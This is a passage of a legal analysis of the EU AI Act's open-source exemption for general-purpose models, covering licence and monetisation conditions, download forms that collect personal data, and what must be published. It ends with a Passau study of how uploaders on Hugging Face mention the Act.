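This answer doesn't solve the practical problem, because a summary does not let anyone reproduce or inspect the data, and exempt providers still need not publish their training code. Requiring more would probably take an amendment to the Act, and legislators have no agreed definition to copy. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no settled consensus on how traditional open-source principles apply to model weights. Baker (2026), in *Europe and Open Source AI*, describes a split between people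 who want all training data released and people who think copyright and privacy make that impractical. Baker, who co-founded the Mozilla project, suggests the Open Source Initiative's definition as a minimum for public funding. Baker also wants a body such as the AI Office to ensure that anyone claiming the Act's exemptions meets published criteria. The guidelines now supply criteria for general-purpose models, but developers still decide for themselves whether their licences meet them.

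It can also be argued that the test is too strict. A company that restricts only its largest competitors still gives almost everyone else the weights and the right to build on them. The published files contain as much information about the model as they would under Apache 2.0, so the Commission's argument that open releases are already transparent applies equally to both. The restriction matters more for the exemption's other purpose, which is to encourage research and growth. A start-up that builds on such a model may need the developer's permission just as its product succeeds, which makes the model a less secure basis for a business. The Open Source Initiative likewise argues that limits on user numbers or commercial use contradict the reasons for having an exemption.

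## What counts as monetisation and what must be published

The example company will release its weights under Apache 2.0, so its licence qualifies. It also wants to earn money from the model, and recital 103 in the Act's preamble limits how it can do that and keep the exemption. According to the European Commission's *Recital 103* page, AI components "provided against a price or otherwise monetised" should not benefit from the exemption. Monetisation includes selling technical support or other services related to the component, and using personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. There is an exception for transactions between microenterprises. Offering components through open repositories is not in itself monetisation, so although an upload can place a model on the market, it does not by itself remove the developer's exemption.

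Article 53(2), which creates the exemption, does not mention monetisation. In the consultation draft, the AI Office inferred from the word "free" in "free and open-source licence" that the model must not be monetised. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, points out that software developers use the word differently. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' rights over software, uses "free" to refer to freedom, not price, and the Open Source Initiative also lets people sell open-source software. In the final guidelines, the Commission made monetisation a separate condition and based it on the recital. Recitals are not binding, so a provider that charged for its model could argue in court that the Commission had added a condition. This argument would seldom save the provider's exemption, because Article 53(2) also requires the weights to be publicly available,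 and weights behind a paywall hardly meet that requirement.

### Which ways of earning money end the exemption

In paragraphs 85 to 89 of the guidelines, the European Commission sorts business arrangements like this:

| Arrangement | Monetisation? |
|---|---|
| Free academic use, with payment for commercial use or for use above a certain scale | Yes |
| Paid support or services that are inseparable from the model or its security, and without which it would not work or be accessible | Yes |
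| Compulsory purchase of support, training or maintenance to get access | Yes |
| Hosting only on the provider's own site, which charges for access or shows paid advertisements | Yes |
| Required processing of personal data, unless strictly for the model's security and without commercial gain | Treated in the same way |
| Optional paid services that do not affect free use of the model | No |
| Premium versions, extra tools, update systems, extensions or plug-ins, if the free model stays open and usable | No |
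| Transactions between microenterprises | No |

A model counts as monetised if people have to give something in return for the model itself. The provider can still earn any amount from optional extras.

This is more generous than many people expected. The Center for Data Innovation's *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI* (2024) warned that a company would lose the Act's separate exemption for open-source AI systems if it sold technical support or covered its costs with targeted advertisements. In its draft guidelines, the AI Office was similarly strict about models and wanted even their associated services to be free. The final text allows optional support, but still doesn't allow advertisements on the only site that offers the model.

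The guidelines' reading is also more lenient than the recital, which mentions technical support without distinguishing optional from mandatory support. A provider can rely on that reading for now, but the Court of Justice could interpret the recital literally if it heard a case.

Under the table's wording, hosting counts as monetisation only if it is exclusive, so a company that shows advertisements on its own download page can avoid this by also uploading the model to a free hub. A law firm writing on LexBlog explains the hosting example as a concern about vendor lock-in, which fits this reading. Paid security work is less clear. The Commission's description covers a service only if the model would not work or be accessible without it, so selling a security fix does not qualify if the model runs without the fix. But if a provider published a model with a known serious flaw and sold the repair,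 others could argue that the free version was not really usable.

The term "dual licensing" could also mislead. In software, it often means that everyone may use a program under a share-alike licence, while companies that want to keep their modified versions closed can buy a different licence. Commercial use is free under that arrangement, and companies pay only for release from the share-alike term. The arrangement therefore differs from the Commission's example and probably does not count as monetisation, although the Commission does not discuss it.

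The exception for microenterprises is narrow because both sides of the transaction must qualify. In EU law, a microenterprise is normally a business with fewer than ten staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. The exception therefore doesn't cover a three-person start-up that sells a bank access to its model. Even if all the start-up's customers were microenterprises, charging them for the model would conflict with the free access that paragraph 79 requires. The exception is more likely to help a microenterprise that asks other microenterprises for personal data.

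### When a download form counts as payment

In paragraph 87, the European Commission treats a model like a monetised one if people must let someone process their personal data to access, use, modify or redistribute the model. The only exception is processing that is strictly limited to the model's security and brings no commercial or financial gain. The Commission applies this rule even though it writes that personal data cannot be a commodity because its protection is a fundamental right.

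The recital also allows processing to improve compatibility or interoperability, and the AI Office kept all three purposes in its draft. A developer who required users to send error reports containing personal data, to make the model work better with other software, could therefore cite the recital but not the guidelines. The guidelines are easier to satisfy in another respect, because paragraph 87 covers only data that people have to provide, whereas the recital covers any use of personal data for a purpose other than those three. Under paragraph 87, collecting personal data for an optional newsletter does not count as monetisation.

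If the example company's page on a hub requires a name and an email address before download, paragraph 87 applies because access depends on providing personal data. But paragraph 79 allows user verification for safety and security. The two paragraphs are compatible if the company uses the details only to verify who is downloading the model. If its sales staff write to the addresses, it loses the exemption. Whether the company can email users about new versions, as the Apertus team does, could depend on the content, since a warning about a security flaw serves the model's security but a product announcement does not.

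Paragraph 79 mentions safety as well as security, however, while paragraph 87 mentions only the security of the model. Checking that a user is not trying to build a weapon protects the public rather than the model, so paragraph 87, read literally, would count that check as monetisation and undo much of what paragraph 79 allows. It would also cover practically every download, since a web server has to process the visitor's IP address, which EU law often treats as personal data. This would contradict the recital's assurance about open repositories. The Commission was more likely thinking of developers who demand data because it is worth money to them.

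Published advice tends to cover only part of the rule. Slaughter and May tell readers that user verification is acceptable but do not mention paragraph 87, so a company relying on their advice might harvest email addresses. Hugging Face lists collecting user data as a condition of access as a practice that ends the exemption, but leaves out the exception for security, so a company relying on its advice might drop a harmless identity check. The safest course is to offer a second official download without a form, because access then requires no personal data. A company that needs the form should be able to explain what each field is for and should keep the answers away from its marketing department.

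### Three business models for the example release

The company's first plan is to publish the weights on a hub and charge for an API. The company would keep the exemption because the API is an optional service under paragraph 88, and people can use the model without it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes, so a developer can run it on one good graphics card. The Apache licence also lets other companies host the model and undercut the API's price.

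The French consultancy inno3 is less confident, warning in *Open Source and AI* that a provider may lose the exemption by offering hosting, fine-tuning services or a paid API, and that the dividing line remains unclear. The recital partly supports this warning, since it mentions services offered "through a software platform". But under paragraph 88, the warning does not apply to an API that is truly optional. It would be right if the company published the weights in a form that worked only with its own paid service.

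The company could instead publish the weights of one version and sell a stronger one. Paragraph 88 allows this, so the free version keeps the exemption as long as people can still obtain and use it freely. The paid version does not qualify, because its weights are not public. If the company made both versions from the same pre-training run, the Commission treats them as one model, and the technical documentation for the paid version would have to describe the training they share. A company based outside the EU would also need a representative for the paid version. The exemption would then save it little more than the paperwork specific to the free release. The Commission does not explain in the guidelines how the exemption works when only some versions of a model are open, so this is an inference from its other rules.

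A provider that makes its model free for academics but charges companies loses the exemption for two reasons. This arrangement is the first example of monetisation in paragraph 86, and a licence that reserves commercial use also fails the licence test. Charging only very large customers would not preserve the exemption either, because the Commission counts payment for use above a certain scale as monetisation.

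### Whether the monetisation test is worth having

Industry groups and lawyers have criticised the test for different reasons. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission published in the German parliament's lobby register, responded to the draft guidelines. It proposes that monetisation should cover only revenue-generating uses outside the open-source licence. Paid hosting and fine-tuning would never count, because an open licence permits them. The Commission's final text reaches the same result for most companies that sell such services, but the proposed rule would go further. A provider that offered its model only on its own paid site could argue that its fees were not monetisation, because an open licence lets anyone charge for hosting.

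Kazeeva objects that it is unclear why commercial use should exclude an open model from favourable treatment. The objection has force because the Commission justifies the exemption by the transparency of open models and their contribution to research and growth, and neither depends on whether the developer earns money. One could reply that a company with revenue from a model can afford to document it, but the Commission does not make that argument.

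The monetisation test changes fewer outcomes than this dispute suggests, because most arrangements in the table would not qualify for the exemption even without it. Free academic use with paid commercial use fails the licence test, and compulsory purchases or paid hosting conflict with the rule that anyone can obtain the model without payment. The monetisation test makes a difference mainly for advertisements and personal data, where users pay no money, and these are also the cases in which the guidelines are hardest to apply. According to the LexBlog post, it remains to be seen whether the guidance is detailed enough to help companies interpret the rules.

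### What the company must publish

For the open-source exemption, Article 53(2) requires the provider to publish the model's parameters, including the weights, and information on its architecture and usage, in addition to offering a free download under a qualifying licence. In paragraph 91 of the guidelines, the European Commission adds that the format and level of detail must enable people to access, use, modify and distribute the model.

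Under paragraph 92, the usage information must at least cover the model's input and output modalities (such as text or images), capabilities and limitations. It should also describe the technical means needed to build the model into an AI system, such as instructions, infrastructure and tools, and where relevant the right configuration for the intended uses. The April draft included none of this and called only for supporting documentation that was clear and specific enough.

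The example company could meet the condition with three items on its hub page. It would upload the weights in a common file format, with a configuration file giving the number of layers, their size and the other figures that software needs to rebuild the network. It would write a model card stating that the model takes in and produces text, and listing its languages, maximum input length, strengths and common failures. It would provide instructions covering the required memory and software and the request format.

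Some releases would not qualify for the exemption even with the weights online. People must be able to modify the model, and a heavily compressed copy may run well but be difficult to train further, which is a problem if the company publishes nothing else. A model with an unusual design may not run without the developer's own code. Kazeeva notes that the Act does not say whether information on architecture and usage includes source code. Paragraph 91 gives a partial answer, suggesting that the company must publish the code people need to run the model but not the code used to train it. The Commission sets no minimum for architecture information, so developers have to judge how much detail is enough.

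Kazeeva also argues that the exemption has little practical value, because a provider must publish nearly everything it no longer has to document. This is largely right for the documentation meant for companies that build on the model. Beyond what an exempt provider must publish, that documentation mainly adds information about the data, which the public training summary already partly covers.

The argument is weaker for the documentation that the AI Office can request, which also includes evaluation results, design choices, and measures to detect unsuitable data sources and bias. Kazeeva replies that most of this would have to be public under the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, but the Act does not require anyone to meet that definition. A company that publishes only what the Commission asks for saves real work in preparing the file and keeping it up to date.

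### What uploaders say about the Act on Hugging Face

*Studying AI Act Mentions*, published by University of Passau researchers in November 2026, provides evidence on how developers have responded. The researchers collected the public models, datasets and Spaces (demonstration apps) created on Hugging Face up to 2 September 2026, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The material included more than 4.2 million repository cards, one million discussions and 73 million commits (recorded changes to files), though the study's breakdown of commits adds up to about 72 million.

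The researchers searched all of it for the Act's name, abbreviation and number. Two people independently labelled each of the 3,332 matches and agreed on 96 per cent of them. They then discarded text in other languages and false matches, many of which came from "aia", the code for the Arosi language. That left 1,567 genuine mentions:

| What the text does | Cards | Discussions | Commits |
|---|---|---|---|
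| States compliance or assigns responsibility | 1,129 | 16 | 63 |
| Explains the Act or uses it as material | 137 | 7 | 34 |
| Offers a tool for assessing compliance | 116 | 3 | 35 |
| Alleges a violation | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| Claims that the Act does not apply | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,394 | 41 | 132 |

Subtracting the other categories from the total leaves 116 cards with compliance tools. Only 1,012 cards in that total belonged to models, or about one in every 2,000 model cards. In most mentions, the owner took a sentence or two to say that the model complied or that compliance was up to users. One owner claimed that a model was outside the rules because it was trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, and attributed that threshold to the Act instead of the guidelines. One person opened ten of the 15 discussions that alleged violations, so the discussions offer little evidence that users are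 policing the rules.

The researchers suspect that many silent publishers mistakenly rely on the exemption, but they did not test this. They searched for mentions of the Act and did not check whether individual models met the exemption's conditions. They also make a small error in describing those conditions by including information about training, which the Commission does not require for the exemption.

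Their suspicion rests on older research by others. Liang and colleagues examined 32,111 model cards and found that fewer than half of models had one. Longpre and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of the datasets they audited on Hugging Face and GitHub lacked licence information, although a model need not have the same licence as the datasets it was trained on. The Passau study itself found that 66 per cent of the roughly three million models now have a card, but the researchers checked only that the file existed, not whether its contents were useful.

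The most relevant of the older figures comes from Stalnaker and colleagues, who found that only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. But some of the others may have had a licence in an ordinary text file, and many models on the hub are too small or too lightly modified for their uploaders to count as providers. To find out how often developers wrongly rely on the exemption, researchers would need to start with models above the 10^23 indicator and check each one's licence, download form and model card against the Commission's conditions.
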